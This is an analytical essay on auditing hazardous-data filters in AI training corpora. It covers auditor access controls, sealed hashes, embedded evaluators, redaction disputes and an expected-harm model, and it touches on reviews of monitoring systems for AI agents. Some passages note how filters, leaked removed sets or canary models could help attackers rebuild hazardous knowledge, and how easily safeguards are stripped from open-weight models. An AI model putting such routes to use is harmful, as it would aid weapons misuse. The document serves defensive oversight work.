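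If an auditor's tool runs on another company's servers, every document the auditor asks about leaves the developer's premises. That company may be a rival of the developer. It may log the text, and its misuse monitors would probably flag the most hazardous documents for its staff to keep and read. A tool on the auditor's own laptop avoids sending documents to another company but can still leave copies in chat histories and temporary files.

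The safest arrangement is to run the isolated open-weight model suggested earlier inside the developer's building. After the audit, somebody wipes the machine, and the auditor keeps only the model's version number, the instructions and the bare labels. Another auditor could then repeat the work on the same documents, although a language model may not give the same answers twice. The developer should not read the logs while they exist. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an evaluator's test inputs and outputs without the evaluator's consent, and the same promise could cover these logs.

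### Controls on people and devices

In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued that technical, physical and legal safeguards could make deep access reasonably secure. Brundage and colleagues have since described several of these safeguards in more detail, most of them borrowed from other industries. Companies considering a merger, for example, use "clean teams", whose members may read the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

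On-site work is the simplest control, and OpenAI has already used it. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to review OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Both were accompanied on site and used OpenAI devices that "never left the premises", according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. This prevents the most likely accident, a lost laptop, but doesn't stop a determined person from photographing a screen.

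Monitored devices discourage copying and help investigators trace a leak. They also show the developer which documents interest the auditor. Screen recording makes a new copy of any hazardous material displayed, so the monitoring software should log which files the auditor opened, but not their contents.

Splitting an audit among several people limits what any one of them learns, but it matters how the lead auditor divides the documents. Take the earlier method with five necessary steps, each in a different paper, and suppose there are five readers. If the lead auditor gives one reader the whole subject, that reader sees all five steps. If each paper goes to a reader at random, the chance that one person receives all five is

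5 × (1/5)⁵ = 1/625, or about 0.2%

If the papers are divided at random, a reader who sees only one step may not realise that they are dangerous together. Random division also requires five people who can judge the subject, and some fields may not have that many.

Contracts can add penalties for careless handling. Brundage and colleagues mention non-disclosure agreements, liability for breaches and professional sanctions. Ordinary non-disclosure agreements usually exempt information that is already public, and most of a removed set comes from public web pages, so an auditor could copy hundreds of hazardous pages without breaking the agreement. The contract therefore needs a separate clause that covers the selection itself, whether or not each page is public.

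### Memory and later employment

Auditors will remember some of what they read despite these controls. Few could reproduce a genetic sequence or a page of code the next day, but a general idea is much easier to remember, and it may be all a specialist needs. On-site work therefore protects better against leaks of dangerous details (Bostrom's "data hazards") than of dangerous ideas ("idea hazards").

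A developer could also restrict where auditors work afterwards. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and the companies they audit, mainly to keep auditors independent. The developers worry more about trade secrets. Reuters reported in October 2026 that one measure under discussion would stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

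Restrictions like these do little to reduce the risk from weapons-related knowledge. A virologist who remembers a dangerous method is no more of a threat at a rival AI company than at home. The risk would be greater in a laboratory that holds pathogens, but many virologists work in such laboratories, and hardly any would agree to conduct an audit if it barred them from returning.

The restrictions would also limit how many developers the few qualified auditors could cover. In the earlier illustration, 12 virologists were cleared, independent and available. If each audit needed four of them and nobody could work for two developers in the same year, they could cover three developers that year. Without the rule, they could cover more. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, also generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from taking another job, although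 a developer and an evaluation firm could still agree on whom the firm sends. A short ban may be reasonable to protect trade secrets or independence, but it's better to reduce the hazard by limiting what each person reads.

### Keeping the evidence or destroying it

The American rule that auditors must keep working papers for seven years followed the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001, when staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, shredded large numbers of Enron documents. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the next year, and regulators set the seven-year period. The papers must allow an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand what the original auditor did and concluded. The file closes soon after the audit report comes out, and after that auditors may add to it but not remove anything.

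Brundage and colleagues write that AI auditors should document their work well enough for another auditor or an oversight body to reproduce the method and verify the results. If an auditor deletes everything after approving a filter, nobody can tell whether the approval was careful, careless or dishonest.

The case for deletion is that each copy can leak for as long as it exists. Suppose, purely for illustration, that any stored copy has a 1% chance of leaking each year. The chance of at least one leak in seven years is

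- 1 − 0.99⁷ ≈ 7% for one copy
- 1 − 0.99²¹ ≈ 19% for three copies, held by the developer, the auditor and a government body

This estimate assumes that the leaks are independent. The developer may keep its own copy anyway, so the audit adds only the extra risk from the auditors' copies. On these numbers, avoiding extra copies reduces the risk more than shortening the retention period from seven years to five.

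Seven years is also an arbitrary time to keep evidence about a filter. A company might retire a closed model after two years, while people can run an open-weight model for decades. Biological and chemical hazards outlast most software flaws. Keeping the evidence for as long as the model is in use would make more sense, with an earlier review date for biology and chemistry.

### Escrow and sealed hashes

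An auditor could leave the evidence in escrow with the developer, which would lock away the sampled documents and written explanations for a later reviewer and release them only under agreed conditions. No hazardous text would leave the building. But the developer could alter or lose the archive, and the evidence might disappear if the company failed.

A government body would be harder for the developer to influence and would probably outlast the developer. But it would hold an additional copy of the samples, and an archive of samples from several developers would attract spies. A political change could also end the arrangement, as Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration showed. Government escrow makes most sense for nuclear documents, because the Department of Energy already has approved storage and staff who may read them.

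Sealed hashes solve the problem of tampering without an additional copy. The procedure for a sample of 3,000 documents would be as follows:

1. While on site, the auditor combines each document with its own long random number and computes a hash of the two together.
2. The auditor takes away the 3,000 hashes and leaves the documents and the random numbers with the developer.
3. Years later, a reviewer asks the developer for a document and its number, computes the hash again and compares it with the auditor's.

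A thief who stole the hashes could not match them to public web pages without guessing the random numbers. The developer could not substitute a different document either, because finding another document and number with the same hash is impractical with a modern hash function. At 32 bytes each, the 3,000 hashes would take less than 100 kilobytes.

However, a hash cannot restore a document the developer has deleted. Brundage and colleagues recommend that when a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should assume the withheld evidence was unfavourable (an "adverse inference"). The same rule could apply to missing documents. For most biology, chemistry and cyber material, escrow with the developer, checked by sealed hashes, seems the best compromise.

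### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for months, see more than visitors do, so the rules on what they may keep and publish matter more. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. The argument is at least as strong for data filtering, which a developer completes before training begins.

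On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR this kind of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows the information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

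Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the first tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. Those in the third also get employee-like access. METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio therefore has the weakest right to publish, although its work is the closest to hazardous-data filtering. This seems to be due more to the partnership being new than to any rule about hazard, since Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

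OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says assessors may receive training and evaluation data where their work requires it. That data would help someone auditing a filter, but the announced projects are about whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI would notice if they didn't. The pilot appears much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and decides on requests for further access, although Transluce will publish what it asked for and what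 OpenAI refused.

Money can also affect independence, because an evaluator with a larger contract at stake may be less willing to contest a redaction. METR and Transluce accept no payment for this work, though the developers supply access and computing. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation by Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators wrote in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

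### Disputes over publication in 2026

Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". Reuters then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Their stated worry was that findings could reveal trade secrets. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

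Both companies disputed the description. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. It confirmed that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve the full text, that it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether there had been major redactions.

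The sources were anonymous, but other evidence supports part of the story. Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. OpenAI's description of its practice also doesn't match its summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report on its monitoring system and agreed to publish only a broad summary. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they expected later evaluations to be more transparent.

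The Hugging Face investigation shows how a developer can influence a report without a veto. The investigation grew from a two-day visit to six days over three visits, and the researchers received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Goyal and colleagues note that OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR and Redwood also changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, the report omitted nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that concern about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had shaped some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

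Apollo Research negotiated somewhat better terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact independently. The table compares the main published terms.

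| Assessment | What the developer can keep out of the public report | What the evaluator can disclose about that |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood, OpenAI's monitoring system | Everything except a broad summary, and sensitive details within it | Nothing about redactions without OpenAI's agreement |
| METR, embedded at Anthropic | Narrowly defined categories | That it disagrees with a redaction |
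| SecureBio, Anthropic's risk report | The whole report, since it needs approval | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Transluce, OpenAI's tests of its models | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Confidential information and unconfirmed staff statements | How redactions and refusals limit its conclusions |

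The right to disclose redactions has already proved useful. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The project began before the embedded programme. METR stated at the top of the report that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It also included a table describing important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers still cannot check the conclusions, but they know how much they are relying on METR's judgement.

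### Telling hazard from embarrassment

A developer might redact a passage because it is hazardous, because a competitor could use it, or because it looks bad, and evaluators often cannot prove which. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the November redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the withheld details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, worsening the risks. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Both reasons may be sincere, but they support different treatment, since a trade secret may be worthless in two years while a weapons hazard may not fade at all.

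People can read the same document and disagree sharply about whether it is sensitive. In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers for allegedly leaking information. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the supposed leak was a document about safety and security. He said he had removed what he considered sensitive before sending it to three outside researchers for comment. He also linked his dismissal to his criticism of OpenAI's security, but the company has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. Unless someone independent reads the document, outsiders have no good way to choose between the two accounts.

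An obvious test would be to ask whether the developer would redact the same passage if the result were favourable. That works for many trade secrets but not for filtering. "The filter missed most documents about this toxin" helps an attacker, while "the filter caught nearly all of them" does not, so an honest developer might redact only the bad news. An independent redaction reviewer could instead take each disputed passage through four steps:

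1. The developer states whether its reason is hazard, trade secrecy or a legal duty such as customer privacy.
2. The reviewer checks whether the passage would really help an attacker or a competitor, beyond what they could already find.
3. If it would, the reviewer writes a more general version that removes the help but keeps the finding.
4. If the developer objects to that version too, it must explain what harm remains. Damage to its reputation does not count.

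The sentence about the toxin could become "the filter missed most documents on one of the twelve subjects tested". An attacker could not tell which subject to exploit, and a rival would learn nothing about how the filter works. If the developer still wanted the sentence removed, it would most likely be to avoid embarrassment.

In the United States, Executive Order 13526 similarly forbids officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment or conceal wrongdoing, and an appeals panel with members from several agencies can overrule them. AI auditing has nothing quite like that panel. Transluce can take a dispute over redactions to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its unredacted findings. The committee belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI, the company whose redactions are in dispute, although Transluce calls the committee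 independent. A reviewer chosen jointly by the developer and the auditor would be more credible. This would give one more person access to hazardous text, but the reviewer would see only the disputed passages and could read them on site.

A developer can also delay a finding without deleting it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers often give software companies about 90 days for the same reason. A filter's mistakes are harder to fix than a software flaw, because removing a missed document from the corpus does not change a model already trained on it, and retraining a flagship model may take months. If the developer has released the weights, it cannot fix the copies that others have downloaded. The auditor should therefore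 agree on a fixed publication date before the work starts, and leave out details that would still help an attacker on that date.

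## Does auditing spread the hazards that filtering removes?

Controls on what auditors copy and publish make a leak less likely but can't rule it out. A critic could therefore argue that auditing defeats its own purpose, because the developer removes dangerous text to stop it from spreading and then shows it to outsiders. The argument has four premises:

1. Filtering creates a concentrated collection of hazardous text.
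2. Auditing gives more people access to that collection, or creates new copies of it or pointers to it.
3. This makes misuse more likely than public sources already make it.
4. The added harm is greater than the harm that auditing prevents.

If any of these is false, the argument fails.

### Whether the removed set has to exist

Filtering concentrates hazardous text in the removed set. In the earlier illustration, documents on the target subject were about five hundred times as common there as in the retained set.

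But a developer does not have to keep the collection. The filter could immediately discard each document it flags and record only a row number and a score. An auditor could then no longer check the filter's precision, but could still search the retained set for documents the filter missed, which is the more important check.

Deleting the removed set offers limited protection. A developer will probably keep its unfiltered corpus to train later models, and anyone who can run the filter over that corpus can recreate the removed set. If the corpus came from a public web collection, a thief might be able to identify the missing documents without the filter, by comparing the retained set with the public original. The hazardous documents would usually be mixed with many harmless ones, because developers also remove duplicates and low-quality pages. Still, an auditor should not assume that a full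 copy of the retained set is safe to take away.

### How many people an audit adds

An auditor looking for missed documents can work from the retained set, partly through remote searches, without opening the removed set. But the audit still produces a new list that points to hazardous documents. The list can be short, because about ten missed documents may be enough to show that a filter is faulty.

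When auditors need to read removed documents, the risk they add depends on how many people already have access. If 100 of the developer's staff can open the removed set, five auditors reading a sample on site would increase the number of people with access by 5%, and each would see only a small part of the set. If only two employees had access, the same five auditors would more than triple the number. Outsiders may also be riskier than employees, because the developer can supervise employees for longer. Even careful vetting sometimes fails.

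An audit could also reduce exposure. An auditor who asks the developer to account for every copy of the removed set might find copies that nobody needs, and the developer could delete them.

### What a thief would gain

Most of a removed set comes from public web pages, so a leak mainly reveals which material the filter removed. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra describes getting information out of a model as "one small step" on a long pathway to an attack. Whether the information came from a model or a stolen document, an attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, and release it.

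A determined attacker might still find the selection of texts more valuable than the texts themselves. In their protein study, Maiwald and colleagues found that reversing a filter takes very few resources once somebody has the right data, so that data may be the main thing an attacker lacks.

*Deep Ignorance* further trained its models on 80,000 documents from the last phase of training that its classifier had scored as most worrying. Separately, it trained them on the same amount of text, about 150 million tokens, from the papers that experts had collected for WMDP. The expert papers raised the models' WMDP scores noticeably more. This suggests that the expert collection would be more useful to a thief than the highest-scoring removed documents. But the comparison favours the expert papers, because some of them were used to write WMDP questions. *Deep Ignorance* also predicts that the gap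 would shrink if an attacker had the whole removed set.

How much a leak helps an attacker also changes as AI models improve. *Deep Ignorance* argued in a footnote that a model with a search tool probably gives an attacker little extra help, since the attacker could use the search tool without the model. O'Brien (2026), who led the filtering work, now thinks he relied too much on the chatbots of summer 2025. He says he can already write code but still gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that automate his experiments. If a capable model can help someone apply a document, a stolen document becomes more useful. However, the same models make public pages easier to find, so a stolen selection saves less work. It is not clear which effect is larger.

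The third premise is therefore plausible for an attacker who has money and skill but doesn't know what to read. It is weak for a novice, who would probably fail at a later step, and for a government with its own specialists.

### The filter as a search tool

A classifier that finds dangerous text for deletion can also help someone collect it. O'Brien and colleagues ran their whole pipeline in about a day and a half on 80 high-end AI chips (Nvidia H100s). That is 2,880 chip-hours, or about $8,600 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. Someone with a stolen filter could run it over a public web collection for a similar sum and build their own version of the removed set. A developer that locks up the removed set but gives out copies of the classifier therefore leaves much of the hazard unprotected.

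However, an attacker could sort documents without the developer's classifier by giving a general-purpose model written instructions, as Anthropic's team did. Stealing the classifier would mainly make the search cheaper and let the attacker benefit from the developer's labels.

Some filters are much more dangerous than others if they leak. Chen and colleagues tried six methods, including a list of names associated with weapons and several kinds of classifier. The list reveals what the developer worries about, and a classifier returns only a score. For another method, they trained a "canary model" on harmful documents and flagged any page that it predicted much better than an ordinary language model did, because a model predicts text better when it resembles its training data. But a language model trained on weapons text may also be able to write it, so a leaked canary model could be worse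 than a leaked document.

The small classifier that Chen and colleagues finally chose is probably safer to audit. An auditor can test it by submitting documents on the developer's computers, without taking a copy.

### What the Deep Ignorance team released

O'Brien and colleagues publicly released 18 models, the filtering code, and the instructions they gave a language model to extract keywords. Their public collection also includes both unfiltered training datasets, which contain about 410 million and 89 million documents.

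The team withheld the documents it removed, and the collection does not list the filtered datasets or the trained classifier. Leaving out the filtered datasets was important, whether or not the team did it for safety, because anyone with both the filtered and unfiltered data could have found the removed documents by comparing the two. But every removed document is still somewhere in the unfiltered data, so withholding the removed set hides only which documents were removed. A person who made a similar keyword list could recover much of the set.

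O'Brien and colleagues write in their blog summary that they could be "relatively transparent" because they had filtered a proxy, which is not unsafe in itself. They add in the paper that their models are weaker than existing open models of a similar size and that they used no new attacks. The release also had considerable scientific benefit, because other researchers can compare models that differ only in their training data. The team invites them to look for conditions in which filtering fails. On balance, the release seems reasonable.

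The same reasoning would not justify publishing a filter aimed at real weapons text. Maiwald and colleagues, who worked with actual viral proteins, withheld much more. A commercial developer could compromise between publication and secrecy by letting a few people audit its claims under supervision and showing everyone else only the conclusions.

O'Brien has since had doubts about the project, though not about the data it released. He worries that the paper gave "a too rosy picture" of filtering and that companies are treating filtering as a robust safeguard, although he considers it insufficient on its own for open-weight models. He also wants to write about how well-intentioned safety research can avoid doing more harm than good. An auditor's approval could create the same overconfidence even if no documents leak.

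### When a finding helps an attacker

An audit report can be hazardous even if it quotes none of the training data, because attackers can learn where to look from a description of a gap in the filter. But if the auditor doesn't disclose the gap, the model's users and any official who relies on the developer's claim will go on trusting a faulty filter.

The report helps an attacker more when the gap would have been hard to find without it. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it in private, so a report mainly saves the attacker time. With a closed model, which people can use only through the developer's service, each test question might alert the developer, and a published report would spare the attacker that risk. The developer of a closed model can reduce the danger by blocking questions on the subject before the report comes out. An open-weight developer can't do this after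 release, but a report that describes the subject only in general terms can still warn users.

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in a different safeguard. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), the company revealed that its classifiers for bioweapons-related conversations had been off for 11 months of contractors' chats, about 133 million exchanges, and downgraded its own verdict from February. The disclosure showed readers that an earlier assurance had been too strong, and it gave attackers almost nothing they could use if the classifiers were back on by the time of publication. A gap in a training-data filter is harder to disclose safely because it usually takes longer to fix.

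### An expected-harm comparison

The fourth premise is about quantities, so it helps to write them down. Let *n* be the number of people to whom the audit gives access, *q* the chance that any one of them leaks the text, and *L* the average harm from a leak beyond what public sources already allow. Let *f* be the chance that the filter is faulty, *d* the chance that the auditor finds the fault, and *H* the average harm avoided when that happens. If people leak independently,

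- harm added = [1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ] × *L*
- harm avoided = *f* × *d* × *H*

The audit breaks even when the two are equal:

*L* / *H* = *f* × *d* / [1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ]

All the numbers in the table are invented. Each row assumes a 20% chance that the filter is faulty.

| Audit design | People | Chance that each one leaks | Chance of any leak | Chance of finding a fault | Break-even *L* / *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
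| Remote searches and a small sample of the retained set | 2 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 30% | 30 |
| The same, with a sample of the removed set read on site | 5 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 50% | 4 |
| Full copies of the removed set at three organisations | 20 | 2% | 33% | 60% | 0.36 |

In the second row, the audit does more good than harm unless a leak would do over four times as much harm as catching a faulty filter would prevent. In the third row, a leak would cancel the benefit even if it did only about a third as much harm as catching a faulty filter would prevent.

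The designs should also be compared with one another. Suppose the harm from a leak is a fifth of the harm avoided by catching a fault (*L* = 0.2*H*). All three audits would be better than no audit. But compared with the on-site audit, sending out full copies would raise the chance of a leak by about 31 percentage points and the chance of catching a faulty filter by only 2, so the on-site audit would be clearly better. If a leak were three times as harmful as *H*, the lightest audit would be best. The critic's argument is therefore more persuasive against careless access than against auditing in general.

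The formula leaves out false reassurance. Suppose that whenever an auditor approves a faulty filter, people trust the model more and the extra harm is half of *H*. In the second row, this halves the benefit and lowers the break-even ratio from 4 to 2. In the first row, the auditor misses 70% of faulty filters, so the expected harm from false reassurance is

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5*H* = 0.07*H*

The expected benefit is only 0.2 × 0.3 × *H* = 0.06*H*, so the lightest audit would do more harm than good even if nothing leaked. This worry is realistic because developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason to release weights, as the AI Security Institute notes. An auditor with little access can avoid this harm by reporting only what the searches found and not approving the filter as a whole.

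### What nobody has measured

An auditor can count the people with access, but the other inputs have not been measured well. There is no known published leak rate for AI auditors, and without public audits of frontier filters, no one can know how often those filters are faulty.

The chance of finding a fault would be the easiest to measure. A trusted third party could add harmless, specially written documents to a test corpus and count how many an audit team found. This would show how well the team searched, though real hazardous documents might be harder to recognise.

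The harm from a leak is much harder to estimate, because nobody can safely test the whole path from a document to an attack. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that little is known about how the effort put into a hazardous dataset relates to what a model learns from it. The harm an audit prevents is just as uncertain, because it depends on how much the filter would have achieved if it had worked.

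A faulty filter may usually do more harm than a leak, because a popular model is available to many potential attackers at once, while a lost laptop may never reach one. Attackers already use AI models. The Irish Times reports that University of Cambridge researchers found Boko Haram militants using several, including to design explosive devices. No attacker is publicly known to have used a stolen removed set, but this is weak evidence because few such sets exist. A removed set posted online could also reach about as many people as a model.

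### Biology, chemistry, nuclear and cyber

The risk from a leak relative to the risk from a faulty filter varies by field. The judgements in this table are rough because nobody has measured either risk.

| Field | Harm from a leak | Harm that a working filter could prevent | Audit that seems justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | High and long-lasting, especially for a selection ranked by experts | Potentially high, with the best experimental evidence | Retained-set searches, and a small sample of the removed set read on site |
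| Chemistry | Long-lasting, though materials and handling remain obstacles | Uncertain, because few experiments examine chemistry separately | The same as for biology, with less confidence |
| Nuclear | Low for most readers, possibly high for a hostile state | Probably low for individuals, who cannot get the material | Uncleared searches by subject, and a small cleared team for design details |
| Cyber | Often low once users install patches, high for unfixed flaws | Limited, because general coding skill remains | Broad access to old write-ups, tight control of unfixed flaws |

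In biology and chemistry, an auditor who finds medical research among the removed documents can help the developer restore it, a benefit the formula doesn't include. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind told The Irish Times that the information used to create a bioweapon is also used to create an antidote or vaccine. Bloomfield and colleagues want to restrict only a small part of biological data, and they don't want developers to decide alone which data are dangerous.

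In cyber security, filtering may not achieve much even when it works. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced that it had removed cyber-related data from the corpus of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and from the environments it used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. The measures eliminated about a tenth of the successes, and the model still outperformed its predecessor. Nobody had independently verified the results. An audit could establish whether Moonshot removed the data, but the model would have strong hacking skills even if all of it was gone.

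### Open and closed models

Auditing is most useful before a developer releases an open-weight model. Guerra's team found it trivial and cheap to strip the safeguards from such models, so a model's lack of hazardous knowledge may be one of the few remaining obstacles to misuse. The AI Security Institute has warned that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If an auditor finds a serious fault before release, the developer can still filter the corpus again and retrain.

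A closed model has protections besides filtering, such as monitoring. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic detected people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" and banned their accounts. A faulty filter is less harmful if monitoring catches some of the people who exploit it.

However, a leak from the audit would also be worse for an open-weight model. A thief could privately retrain the model on the removed documents, as many times as necessary, to restore the missing knowledge. With a closed model, the thief could read the documents or paste them into a prompt, but usually couldn't retrain the model on them without the developer's help.

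An open-weight developer should therefore arrange the audit before release and have the auditors read the documents on site. Afterwards, it could delete the documents it filtered out, except for the sample the auditors read, and remove the same documents from its unfiltered corpus. A later reviewer could still check the auditors' judgements, and a thief would find a few thousand documents instead of millions.
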